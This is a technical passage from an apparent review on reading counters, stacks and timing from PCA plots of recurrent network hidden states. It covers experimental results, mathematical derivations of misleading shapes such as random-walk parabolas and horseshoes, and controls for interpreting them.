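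Accuracy did not always reveal such failures. For strings of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, trained LSTMs averaged 99.3 per cent when the incorrect strings were random, but 74.4 per cent when they were near misses, with one letter too many or too few. LSTMs with random, untrained recurrent weights and a trained output layer averaged 74.5 per cent. The best trained network reached 87.5 per cent, so some had learned more than the average suggests. Dave and colleagues attribute the failures to a training signal that reaches the cell state only through the hidden state. Suzgun and colleagues trained their LSTMs to make a prediction after every symbol, which may have helped the networks keep an accurate count.

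Saturation also allows another interpretation of the length manifolds in the bracket networks. Suppose a cell-state entry climbs evenly from -1 to 1 over a string of 100 symbols. The corresponding hidden entry moves from -0.76 to 0.76. If the string continues to 1,000 symbols, the cell entry reaches 19, but the hidden entry can only move from 0.76 to 1, so the last 900 symbols move it less than a sixth as far as the first 100 did.

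On a plot of hidden states, the points for those 900 symbols would pile up at one end of the band. Newman and colleagues saw this pattern in many of the +EOS network's states on long strings. A stopped clock would produce the same pattern. Plotting the cell states could distinguish the two cases, because the cell states would keep changing if the clock were still running.

### A count on two components

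How a count appears on principal components depends on what else the network stores. Suppose a network has to read some items, then a trigger symbol, and then write the same number of responses. It could keep a single count c, which rises during reading and falls during writing, and a marker p, which is 0 while reading and 1 while writing. In the simplest case its hidden state would be

$h = c\,u + p\,v$

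where u and v are fixed directions at right angles. The path would climb along a line, jump sideways at the trigger, and come back along a parallel line. Alternatively, the network could hold the number of items fixed, count the responses separately, and stop when the two numbers match. If the two counts had different directions, the path would turn a corner at the trigger instead of reversing, and it would start its second leg from a different point for every number of items.

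Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and Transformers on this task with 1 to 20 items. In a GRU trained with different symbols for items and responses, the first two principal components showed the parallel lines of a single count. The GRU's bounded state evidently did not prevent it from counting to 20.

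To check this reading, they looked for a rotation of the hidden space in which one group of directions carried the count. They copied only the values along those directions from a state in one sequence into a state in another, and let the network continue. If the reading was right, the number of responses would change to match the copied count. Copying a single count worked better than copying either of two separate counts, which agreed with the plot.

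The swaps failed more often when the counts were large and when the two counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues suggest that the networks got more training on small counts, since every sequence includes them. A GRU whose steps shrink as the count grows would also make errors at large counts, and the two explanations are compatible.

They also tried a cruder swap in an LSTM with 20 units. Two of the units rose and fell with the count so closely that they looked like counters when plotted. Copying both units' values from one sequence to another produced the expected number of responses only 39.9 per cent of the time, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Much of the count was in the other units, as in the translation network.

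A small change to the task, using the same symbol for the items and the responses, gave a path that matched neither simple program. The GRU's path again had two parallel lines, but at the trigger the hidden state jumped back to the start of the second line and moved along it in the original direction. Its speed and stopping point depended on how many items the GRU had read.

If two sequences begin the response phase at about the same plotted point, receive the same symbols and then move at different speeds, their states must already differ in some direction that the plot omits. The network therefore probably stores the number of items read outside the two leading components, and the visible line shows progress towards that number.

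Copying directions from a rotated space worked poorly in these networks. When Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map, more than 95 per cent of swaps succeeded. The swaps worked equally well for a single count and for two separate counts. The single count is the difference between the other two, so a sufficiently flexible linear map can find either description in the same states.

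### Counting down to EOS

Dräger goes furthest in connecting a plotted count to when a network stops. The network reads eight symbols, each from a set of 16, then a delimiter and an instruction to make two, three or four copies. It has to output the copies and then EOS. After the instruction, every input is zero and the network does not receive its own output, so it has only its hidden state to rely on.

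Dräger trained five simple tanh networks with 128 units. On new sequences, all five always stopped at the right step, and only one copied a symbol wrongly, once in 512 sequences.

Two runs on the same eight symbols, one instructed to make four copies and the other two, have identical hidden states until the instruction arrives, so any later difference comes from the count. Dräger found that two principal components, computed on other sequences, captured 74.5 per cent of the squared length of this difference on average. The differences traced smooth curves when plotted on those components. Changing four copies to three gave nearly the same curve as changing three to two.

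The difference has to survive up to 32 steps without any help from the input. At each step it changes according to

$\Delta_{t+1} = D_{t+1} W \Delta_t$

where W is the network's recurrent weight matrix, which mixes the entries of the difference, and D is a diagonal matrix that then scales each entry by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is the average slope of the tanh between the two runs' values for that unit. It is close to 1 where the tanh is nearly straight and close to 0 where both runs have saturated on the same side.

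Dräger tested which features of this scaling matter by replacing the factors, recomputing the difference over the last copy, and checking whether the reconstructed states still gave the right output.

| Scaling factors used | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| The true factors | 100% |
| No scaling | 0% |
| True factors assigned to the wrong units | 1% |
| True factors shifted in time | 32% |
| Factors from other sequences | 67% |
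| Average factors for that step | 86% |

The network therefore depends on shrinking particular units at particular steps, and this schedule is largely the same whatever symbols it copies. The reconstructed states used in the check were never fed back into the network, so the check describes how the network carries the count but does not show how it would behave if the factors were altered.

### Steps left, not steps taken

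A network asked for four copies has two left after writing two, as does a network asked for three after writing one. If the hidden state stores only what the network still has to do, it should be the same in both cases. Dräger measured the distance between the two states in such pairs, matched for the stored symbols, the copies left and the position within the copy. On average, it was 0.165 times the distance between states one copy apart.

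The ratio varied, reaching 0.862 at the worst combination of count and position, so the original instruction mattered there almost as much as a whole remaining copy. A second set of five networks, trained on one to six copies, was less uniform. Four learned the task, but only two of those merged their states in the same way at every count. The other two still depended substantially on the original instruction at high counts, so networks can evidently solve this task while retaining information about how they reached their current state.

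Convergence affects which variable should be used to colour a plot. In these networks, a state with eight steps left looks much the same whether the network has written eight symbols or 24. Colouring by steps left would therefore show an orderly sequence, while colouring by position in the output would mix early and late states along the same stretch of the plot. The bracket networks of Newman and colleagues were trained on strings of similar lengths, so steps taken and steps left carried nearly the same information. From their length manifolds, the networks could be counting up from the start or down towards the likely end.

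In a standard plot of these states, the leading components mostly reflect which symbol the network is writing rather than the count, just as the states of the SCAN decoders clustered by action. The network has to keep the states for different symbols well apart because it has 16 possible symbols and a linear output function. Dräger therefore computed the average state for each written symbol and subtracted it from every state in which the network wrote that symbol.

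After this subtraction, a linear fit on the first two components predicted the number of steps remaining in new sequences with an R² of 0.73 to 0.98 across the five networks. In every network, these components gave better predictions than any of the 32 random planes tried. But the analyst had to know what to subtract, and in the worst network the fit didn't explain about a quarter of the variation in steps remaining.

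Within a copy, the state follows a loop that depends on the eight stored symbols. The loop is nearly the same for each copy, but it moves through state space from one copy to the next. When Dräger subtracted the average state of each copy, the paths of successive copies had a mean cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. Shifting one path by a single position reduced this to -0.14. The averages themselves lined up in order of the number of copies left.

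Two components are enough to read the count approximately, but a network usually needs more to produce the right output. In smaller networks on simpler tasks, Dräger kept only the leading components of the first output state and let the network continue. When the stopping time was always the same, tanh networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units needed a median of 2, 3, 3 and 3 components to produce the right output. When a cue set the stopping time, the medians were 4, 6, 14 and 17.

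### Removing one copy

For the intervention, Dräger took the state at the start of a copy with, say, three copies left, and paired it with the state at the same output step in a run on the same eight symbols that was instructed to make one copy fewer. From many such pairs he fitted an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) to turn a state with n copies left into one with n - 1. He then applied the map once to states from new sequences and let the network run with its weights unchanged.

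| Change to the hidden state | Stopped at the intended step | Symbols correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted affine map | 99.5% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Same average shift for every sequence | 82.9% | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Map fitted to targets from the wrong sequences | 45.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Map fitted with its input replaced by an average state | 52.0% | 4.6% | 0% |

The affine map is the one that succeeds, but even a single average shift, applied regardless of the stored symbols, gives a perfect output almost three-quarters of the time. Most of the difference between having three copies left and having two is therefore a movement in a common direction, as one would expect if the count were a position on a line, and the rest depends on the symbols.

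The last two rows are controls that break the link between a sequence and its target state. In these controls, the network gets symbols right at roughly the chance rate of one in 16, so the successful map must have preserved the stored sequence rather than just pushing the network into a generic state that leads to EOS. About half of the control runs still stop at the intended step, so a network can apparently keep some of its timing after losing the content it was copying.

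This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because changing the state changed the output as predicted. But the map acts on all 128 dimensions, so it does not isolate a count. The unmodified network also goes from n copies left to n - 1 when it writes a copy, so the map could be a shortcut to the state the network would reach eight steps later. The experiment shows that the network stops according to its current state rather than how long it has been running, but it does not show that the number of remaining copies is stored in a separate part of that state.

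### Timing without a line

Dräger trained a second kind of network on the same task, a linear state space model. It updates its state without the tanh:

$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$

The 128 entries form 64 pairs. At each step, A rotates each pair by its own fixed angle and rescales it, so the pairs turn like clock hands moving at different speeds.

An idealised version shows how such a network can time an event. Suppose pair q contributes $\cos(\omega_q(s - T))$ to the score for EOS at output step s, where $\omega_q$ is the angle the pair turns through in one step. At step T every cosine equals 1, so the contributions add up. At other steps some cosines are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. To change T, the instruction only has to change the pairs' starting angles.

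The trained models worked in roughly this way. Dräger measured how well the 64 contributions lined up by dividing the length of their sum by the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. Unrelated contributions would score about 1, and 64 identical ones would score 8. At EOS the five models scored between 2.61 and 3.60.

He then changed the angles without changing the lengths. When he rotated the count signal by a different random angle in each pair, between 1.5 and 4.7 per cent of runs stopped at the right step, while at least 99.9 per cent of the copied symbols were still correct. When he rotated it by the same angle in every pair, 27 to 32 per cent of runs stopped at the right step. The signal's relative angles across pairs are therefore necessary for the timing, but they are not enough, because the output function also depends on the absolute angles.

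In another test, he fitted one direction per model so that adding a multiple of it to the first output state would change the number of copies. The models had trained on two, three and four copies. Starting from three, adding multiples of this direction produced one, two, four or five complete copies followed by EOS in 91 to 97 per cent of runs. It worked every time for four, which he had left out of the fitting, but failed for six. Random directions of the same length almost never worked.

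At the first output step, the number of copies corresponds to a distance along a line. At each later step, A turns that line further, by a different amount in each of the 64 pairs. A plot that pools states from all steps would mix these orientations and could easily show no ordering by steps left, even though the model stops on time.

### One countdown or two counters?

The tanh networks could be keeping a single number, the steps left before EOS. They could also be keeping two, the copies left and the position within the current copy. Dräger points out that his experiments cannot distinguish these, because every sequence has eight symbols. With n copies left and p symbols of the current copy already written, the number of steps left is

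$\tau = 8n - p$

Since p runs from 0 to 7, each value of τ corresponds to exactly one pair. For example, when thirteen steps are left, two copies are left and three symbols have been written. A state that stores either τ or the pair therefore determines the other, and the affine map removes one copy and eight steps at the same time. The loops and their moving centres could come from two counters, or from a single countdown combined with the stored symbols.

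Dräger notes that varying the sequence length independently of the number of copies would show whether a network keeps a single countdown or counts copies separately. One could train networks on sequences of, say, five to ten symbols, measure the average shift that removes one copy from eight-symbol sequences, and apply it to a six-symbol sequence with three copies, or 18 steps, left. If the network keeps a single countdown, the shift should subtract eight steps, and EOS should arrive after ten more symbols, in the middle of a copy. If it counts copies separately, the shift should remove one copy regardless of length, and EOS should arrive after 12 more symbols, at the end of the second copy.

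The result would be meaningful only if the shift first worked on new eight-symbol sequences, as it did in 72.8 per cent of cases in the existing networks. The shift might also fail to carry over between lengths for other reasons, and EOS would then appear at neither point. A clear answer would apply to networks trained on mixed lengths, which have a reason to distinguish copies from steps, unlike networks that have only ever copied eight symbols.

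## Which shapes can appear without the memory they suggest?

A plot can show well-separated clusters even if the network has learned nothing about brackets, and a smooth curve ordered by position even if the network has no counter. Colours can also mislead when the variable they represent is correlated with another. Each of these effects has a known cause and a control that takes fairly little work.

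### Clusters before training

Take a hidden state that is a single number between 0 and 1, with the update

$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1}}{3} + \frac{2x_t}{3}$

where the input x is 0 or 1. The first term is never more than 1/3, so the state lies between 0 and 1/3 after a 0, and between 2/3 and 1 after a 1. The symbol before that splits each interval again.

| Last two symbols, latest on the right | Range of the hidden state |
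|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 to 1/9 |
| 1 0 | 2/9 to 1/3 |
| 0 1 | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| 1 1 | 8/9 to 1 |

Each earlier symbol adds another split, a third the size of the previous one. The update is the push rule of the base-3 stack code, with no pop. The network's states therefore have the same nested clusters and gaps as a stack's, even though the network only gradually forgets its input. Two strings with the same last five symbols lead to states within 1/243 of each other, regardless of their earlier symbols.

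Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén explain in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* that the same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose each symbol's update shrinks the distance between any two states to at most ρ times its previous value, with ρ below 1. If two copies of the network start in different states and read the same n symbols, the distance between their states shrinks to at most $\rho^n$ times its starting value. Strings with the same recent symbols therefore lead to nearby states. The argument does not depend on any task, and untrained networks usually meet the condition because researchers normally start training from small weights.

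Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed that clusters in an untrained network's hidden states can easily be mistaken for learning. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had trained recurrent networks on the Reber grammar, a small finite-state grammar from psychology experiments, and credited training for the clusters in the hidden states. Kolen ran every grammatical string of up to eight symbols through an untrained two-unit network with random weights and found that the states clustered by the last two input symbols. In this grammar, those two symbols determine the grammar's state, so the clusters matched the grammar. He suggested that training mostly adjusts how the output function maps existing clusters to outputs.

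The Reber grammar is an easy case because two symbols of memory are enough. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková tried a language that needs more. Each string has a run of opening symbols of two types, followed by the matching closing symbols in reverse order. They grouped the states of untrained 16-unit networks with k-means, counted which symbols followed each cluster in the training data, and used the counts to predict the symbols in new strings. They also fitted Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols alone. They scored both methods by average surprise per symbol, where guessing evenly among the four symbols scores 1.

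| Predictor | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Even guessing | 1.00 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.68 |
| Best Markov model | 0.62 |
| Trained networks | 0.52 |
| Best possible | 0.477 |

The untrained clusters achieved two-thirds of the trained networks' improvement over guessing. On a second dataset, recorded from a chaotic laser, the untrained clusters scored 0.17 and the trained networks scored 0.14, so training added very little. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with a Markov model and with its untrained version. The untrained network should have the same starting weights as the trained one, because a network that starts with larger weights may not forget in this way.

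### When the last symbol gives away the stack

A plot of all hidden states on bracket strings could split neatly by top bracket even if the network remembered only the latest symbol, because that symbol often reveals the top of the stack. After `[`, for example, the top bracket is always `[`. In long Dyck-(2,4) strings from the random walk that Newman and colleagues used, 57 per cent of the states with a non-empty stack come straight after an opening bracket.

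After a closing bracket, the latest symbol does not indicate the type of the bracket now on top of the stack. One control is to plot only the states that follow a closing bracket, next to the same plot for the untrained network. This removes most of the problem, but a network that retains only the last few symbols will still have the top bracket in some cases. After `( [ ]`, for example, the top bracket is the third symbol from the end. The random walk gives the share of cases in which the top bracket is among those last few symbols, counting only states that follow a closing bracket and have a nonempty stack.

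| Symbols remembered | Top bracket within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 7 | 64% |

A stricter control would keep only the states whose top bracket opened more than, say, seven symbols ago. This leaves about 36 per cent of the states, or roughly 135,000 from a million positions. If the clusters for the two types of top bracket remain separate in the trained network and merge in the untrained one, recent input is not a plausible explanation for the separation.

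Newman and colleagues' networks closed brackets correctly on strings of the training lengths, so they must have stored the stack somehow. It is unclear only whether the split between left and right in their plots comes from that memory or from the latest symbol. The separate cluster for the empty stack is better evidence of memory. An empty stack always follows a closing bracket, but so do many non-empty ones, and a network that simply forgot old symbols would mostly mix the two cases together.

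### Curves from a random walk

Clusters of this kind come from fast forgetting. A network that forgets slowly can produce a different false positive, a smooth curve in order of position. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied the extreme case, a point that takes a random step at each moment and never forgets:

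$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$

The steps $\xi_t$ average zero, and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. PCA provably turns such a walk into a series of cosine waves. A continuous-time version of the argument is short enough to give here.

In a high-dimensional space, two random steps are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. The dot product of the positions at times s and t therefore just counts the steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. PCA can work from this table of dot products instead of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvectors of the table directly give the path's coordinates over time. If time runs from 0 to 1, an eigenvector u of the centred table satisfies

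$\lambda u(s) = \int_0^1 \min(s,t)\,u(t)\,dt + \text{constant}$

Differentiating twice gives $\lambda u'' = -u$, and differentiating once shows that u has zero slope at both ends. The solutions are

$u_k(t) = \cos(\pi k t), \quad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2 k^2}$

Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all k is $\pi^2/6$, the eigenvalues add up to 1/6, and component k explains a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first component explains 60.8 per cent and the second 15.2 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent, which the paper rounds up to about 80. The components in Newman and colleagues' bracket plots explained 62 to 68 per cent, so a random walk would pass a test based on explained variance more easily than those plots would.

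The size of each wave is proportional to 1/k. With the first coordinate scaled to $x = \cos(\pi t)$, the second is $y = \frac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi t)$, and a standard identity turns this into

$y = x^2 - \frac{1}{2}$

The path is a parabola, and the walk starts at one tip and ends at the other. It turns exactly halfway through the walk, even though nothing happened then. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, which combine two oscillations of different frequencies. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and actual waves mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted lines.

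The points also bunch at the tips. On the first component, the first tenth of the walk covers 2.4 per cent of the range and the middle tenth covers 15.6 per cent, although the steps are equally long. Bunching at both ends suggests the cosine, though a reader might mistake it for a clock that slows down. A saturating counter that starts near zero bunches only at the late end.

An LSTM's cell state can come close to a random walk if the forget gate stays near 1 and the new content depends on the symbol and averages zero. The state then wanders without counting anything. Its squared distance from the starting point still contains some information about time, because it grows by about the same amount at each step. A non-linear probe could use that distance to estimate the position in a new sequence, but no fixed direction in state space tracks position the way one does in a counter.

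A true counter adds a consistent drift to the walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that, over a long run, the first component then aligns with this drift. One can test for it by computing the components on some sequences and projecting others onto them. A shared counter will put the new states in order of position, but a random walk takes a different direction in each sequence. Shuffling the position labels is a much weaker control, because any smooth path looks more orderly with its true labels than with shuffled ones.

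Most networks lose at least a little of their old state over time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied leaky walks, which keep a fraction 1 - α of the old state at each step. A leaky walk behaves like an ordinary one for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, then stays at a roughly constant distance from the origin. For walks of 1,000 steps, the Lissajous curves were intact at α = 0.0001, began to distort at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1. By their formula, the variances of the first two components differ by no more than about 1 per cent at α = 0.1, so chance can easily mix the waves. A network that loses a tenth of its state at each symbol is therefore unlikely to produce these curves over long strings.

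The theory also assumes far more dimensions than steps, although the simulated curves were still recognisable, if noisier, with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 steps. A translation network with 1,000 units reading a 30-word sentence easily meets this assumption, but a 20-unit LSTM reading 100 symbols is far from meeting it.

### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Sometimes the order of points along a curve is real and only the bend is misleading. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They defined the distance $d$ between two members as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed, then replaced it with $1 - e^{-d}$, which leaves short distances almost unchanged and compresses long ones. Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their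 distances match a given table, produced two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

To explain the shape, they modelled members as evenly spaced points on a line from left to right. The method recovers the straight line from exact distances, but when the distances are compressed, the leading coordinates are close to sines and cosines, and the line bends into a horseshoe. Position along the curve still reflects the left-to-right order, but the second dimension does not represent a second political issue.

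Hidden states can compress distances in the same way. If different units are active at different stages of a sequence, two states 50 steps apart may be no further from each other than two states 20 steps apart, because neither pair shares any active units. A single count stored like this would appear as a curved band, which a reader could mistake for two variables. *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* analyses horseshoes from a table whose entries are $\rho^{|i-j|}$. The correlation between the states of a settled leaky walk at times $i$ and $j$ has the same form, with ρ = 1 - α.

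Neuroscientists have found the same problem in brain recordings. Shinn (2023) used the name "phantom oscillations" for waves that appear in the principal components of data that do not oscillate. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that these waves arise when data change smoothly over time or space, or when the same signal occurs with small shifts.

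*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Suppose every unit responds to an event with the same bump of activity, z(t), but unit i responds slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$. For small shifts,

$z(t + \tau_i) \approx z(t) + \tau_i z'(t)$

The units now carry two time courses, the bump and its slope, and PCA can give each its own component. On a plot of the two components, the state traces a loop back to where it started. A single event produces this loop, though it may look like a cycle or a pair of interacting variables. In a recurrent network, a trigger symbol could produce such a loop if some units respond a step or two later than others.

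A wave-like component can still be meaningful, though. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered this question in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, where a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei arranged proton and neutron numbers in a helix. They kept only the leading components of the network's internal vectors, set the rest to zero, and ran the remaining layers. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the accuracy, so those directions carried information that the network used. The plots also separated even from odd numbers, which smoothness alone would not do. The accuracy result is less specific than the even-odd separation, since a network can use a subspace without using the curve someone sees in it.

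### Which length readings are at risk?

A plot is most likely to mislead when it shows a single trajectory. Each point is close to the one before it, and there is no other trajectory to compare the path with. A slowly changing state would be expected to trace a parabola, with its points in order of position, even if the network had no counter.

Averaging the states at each position over many strings can produce the same curve. The average removes most of the variation between strings and leaves any signal that depends on position, plus sampling error. This error is also smooth over time, because the averages at steps 50 and 51 use the same strings. With 10,000 strings, the error is only about a hundredth of the spread between individual states, but it will still fill the PCA plot if nothing larger is left. The percentage of explained variance will not reveal this, because it refers only to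 the variance among the averages. An analyst can check by averaging two halves of the strings separately and projecting one half's averages onto the other half's components. If the order by position disappears, it came from sampling error.

Random walks are much less likely to produce misleading shapes in plots that pool individual states from many sequences. If each sequence takes its own random walk from a common starting point, the early states lie near the centre and the late ones spread out in all directions, so colouring by position would give something like a target. In the length manifolds of Newman and colleagues' +EOS network, the pooled states instead line up from early to late, which requires many strings to drift in a similar direction. A random walk is therefore a poor explanation for these manifolds, though the drift may serve no purpose.

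Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, took similar precautions with trajectories whose points represent Transformer outputs at successive stages of training, rather than hidden states at successive symbols. They warn that principal components of time series need careful interpretation, citing both Shinn and the random-walk result. They computed one set of components for many training runs together, then projected two known solutions to the task into the same plane, one that memorises the training tasks and a general method called ridge regression. Some runs curved toward ridge regression before ending near the memorising solution.

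The plane explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and a bend alone would have been weak evidence. But the reference points gave the bend a specific meaning, and the models' errors on unfamiliar tasks fell and then rose, as the interpretation predicts. Bracket plots could use reference points too. An analyst could take states with the same stack and recent symbols at positions 20, 50 and 80, fit the PCA without them, and check whether they fall in order along the supposed length manifold.

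### Colours that stand for something else

A plot can show a real gradient that is labelled with the wrong variable. In strings with n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets, the depth equals the position during the first half and the number of steps left during the second. A network that stored only depth would therefore also show a perfect gradient when the first half is coloured by position or the second half by steps left. Recolouring the same points cannot show which variable the network stores if the variables never differ in the data.

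In the random-walk bracket strings, depth and position are much less closely related. Depth is odd after an odd number of symbols and even after an even number, so colouring by odd and even positions would also separate odd depths from even ones. Otherwise, average depth changes with position mainly near the start and end of the string. For Dyck-(2,4), it is 1 after the first symbol and 1.94 after the ninth, close to its long-run value of 2, and it falls again as the string approaches its end. Newman and colleagues also saw the length gradient within clusters that had the same brackets open. Depth cannot vary within such a cluster, so it does not explain the gradient.

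Closeness to the end is a more serious alternative, because the training strings were all of similar length. If the Dyck-(2,4) lengths were spread evenly between 88 and 116 symbols, position and steps left would have a correlation of about -0.96. A network trained on such strings can estimate how far away the end is mainly from how many symbols it has read, so choosing different test strings would not separate the two. Researchers would need to train the network on strings of widely varying lengths, with a cue at the start that gives the length, and then compare states at the same position with different numbers of steps left.

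The current token can also be a confound, especially in short sequences, because a bracket string always starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. Matched strings are a good control. The strings `( [` and `( ) [ ] ( ) ( [` end with the same stack and the same last two symbols, but at positions 2 and 8. With longer balanced stretches at the front, the analyst can vary position while holding constant the stack and as many recent symbols as needed.

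Subtracting each token's average state, as Dräger did with his copying networks, is an alternative that needs no new strings. It works best when each token occurs at many positions. If a token occurs only near the end, its average state includes whatever the network stores about being near the end, so the subtraction removes that too.

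## What can a two-dimensional projection leave out?

A network can also store information that its plot does not show. Low explained variance is a warning that this may be happening, as in the translation networks, where two components explained only about 3 per cent. Even when the plot captures most of the variance, that is only weak evidence that nothing important is missing, because the prediction may depend on the remaining few per cent.

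### Variance and use

Suppose a hidden state has two units. The first is 1 after an opening bracket and -1 after a closing one. The second is 0.1 when the top bracket on the stack is square and -0.1 when it is round. If all four combinations are equally common, the first unit has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. The first principal component then explains 99 per cent of the variance but contains no information about the type of the top bracket.

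Suppose the output function multiplies the second unit by 50 to get the difference between the scores for `]` and `)`. The difference is then 5 or -5, and the correct type gets 99.3 per cent of the probability the network assigns to closing brackets. If an analyst set the second unit to its average of zero, the network would split that probability evenly between the two types. If the state had one more large unit, the small one would not appear in a two-dimensional plot, and the plot would still explain 99.5 per cent of the variance.

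For any score z that is a weighted sum of hidden units, with weights w, the two factors separate exactly. If $a_i$ is the i-th principal component and $\lambda_i$ its variance, then

$\text{Var}(z) = \sum_i \lambda_i (w \cdot a_i)^2$

PCA ranks directions only by $\lambda_i$, without using the output weights. In the example, the large component contributes 1 × 0² = 0 to the variance of the score, and the small one contributes 0.01 × 50² = 25.

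This formula covers only the next prediction, but a recurrent network may use a direction much later. In the base-3 stack code, the third bracket from the top has a weight of 1/27. After two pops, it is on top with a weight of 1/3, so its contribution to the variance is 81 times as large.

Whether the leading components carry the output can depend on the size of the network's output weights before training. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained networks to produce two outputs that together trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. Some networks started with small output weights and others with large ones. If the weights are small, the network needs large activity along them to produce an output of the required size. A little activity is enough when they are large, so the rest of the state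 can vary without affecting the output.

Both kinds of network learned the task, and explaining 90 per cent of the variance took four components in one and five in the other. But the first two components reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99 in the network with small weights and 0.005 in the network with large weights, which needed eight components for a good reconstruction. The plot of the second network also misleadingly showed its state turning the same way for both cues, although its outputs turned opposite ways.

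Schuessler and colleagues found the same effect of output weights on alignment across five neuroscience tasks. They trained with noise, without which large output weights could lead to other, unstable solutions. Newman and colleagues' bracket networks are probably not an extreme case of misalignment, since their first component roughly separates the two types of top bracket, a distinction the output depends on. But Newman and colleagues did not report how much of the output can be reconstructed from the plotted plane, although this would be easy to calculate.

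### What the small components do

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* shows what a plot of a recurrent network can miss. It describes a 512-unit network that remembers its location on a track and has to stop in a reward zone. A cue marks the zone in half of the trials, and in the rest the network has to compute its location from its speed. At every step, the researchers converted the hidden state into principal components, set some of the components to their average values, converted the result back and let the network continue.

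Four components were enough to track location, but the network performed worse when limited to them. It needed 15 to collect more than 99 per cent of rewards, and more than 35 when it moved at speeds unlike those in training. The sixth component explained only 4.1 per cent of the variance, yet fixing it at its average cut performance on trials without a cue by 93 per cent. Fixing components ranked this low had little effect on how well a decoder could find the location from the hidden states. A plot coloured by location could therefore look almost the same before and after the change that caused this drop in performance.

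The loop in the plot shows the network's estimate of its location, but not how the network corrects errors in that estimate. When the speed changed abruptly, the estimate was wrong for one step and then recovered. The researchers split the recurrent weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The two strongest largely generate the activity in the first two principal components. When the researchers kept only those two patterns, the estimate did not recover. Matching the original network's recovery took more than 224 patterns.

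In Transformers, variance can be a far worse guide to which directions the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) studied the vectors that language models pass from layer to layer. In the final layer of GPT-2, a small early model, two of 768 directions carry 90 per cent of the variance. Removing all variation along those two left the predictions on a sample passage unchanged. Keeping only the 32 leading components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

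Quemy also pushed the final vectors a fixed distance in various directions and measured how much the predictions changed. Pushes along the eight directions of highest variance changed them by 0.12 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in GPT-2's middle layers, where 256 components with about 99.9 per cent of the variance still gave a perplexity of 145. It defines a direction's importance as variance times sensitivity, which has the same form as the terms in the formula above.

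GPT-2 is an extreme case, as the variance was much more evenly spread in the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested. But all six models needed 70 to 90 per cent of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5 per cent of its original value.

### Features that are easy to learn

A plot is also more likely to show some kinds of information than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small feedforward networks to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each question had its own output, and the networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

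Figures in a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, show that in the layer just before the outputs, the easy answer accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. On the first two components, the states formed two clean clusters, one for each easy answer, with the hard answers mixed together in both. When the researchers kept only those two components and ran the rest of the network on them, it still answered the easy question perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard question.

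The network used the low-variance direction to answer the hard question. Moving a state along that direction changed the hard answer without affecting the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than changing the easy answer did.

The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy answer first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, so the feature's variance can be spread over more directions. Features present in 10 per cent of examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. This is partly because a feature that shifts the state by a fixed amount adds variance in proportion to p(1 - p), where p is how often it is present. This gives 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one.

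The bias does not always favour the easy feature. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard one, and one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour even though it learned colour first. In Transformers that classified Dyck-(20,10) strings, the maximum depth accounted for most of the variance in the part that read the string, while the type of the first bracket dominated just before the output. A plot of either layer alone would show mostly one of these features, though the network had computed both.

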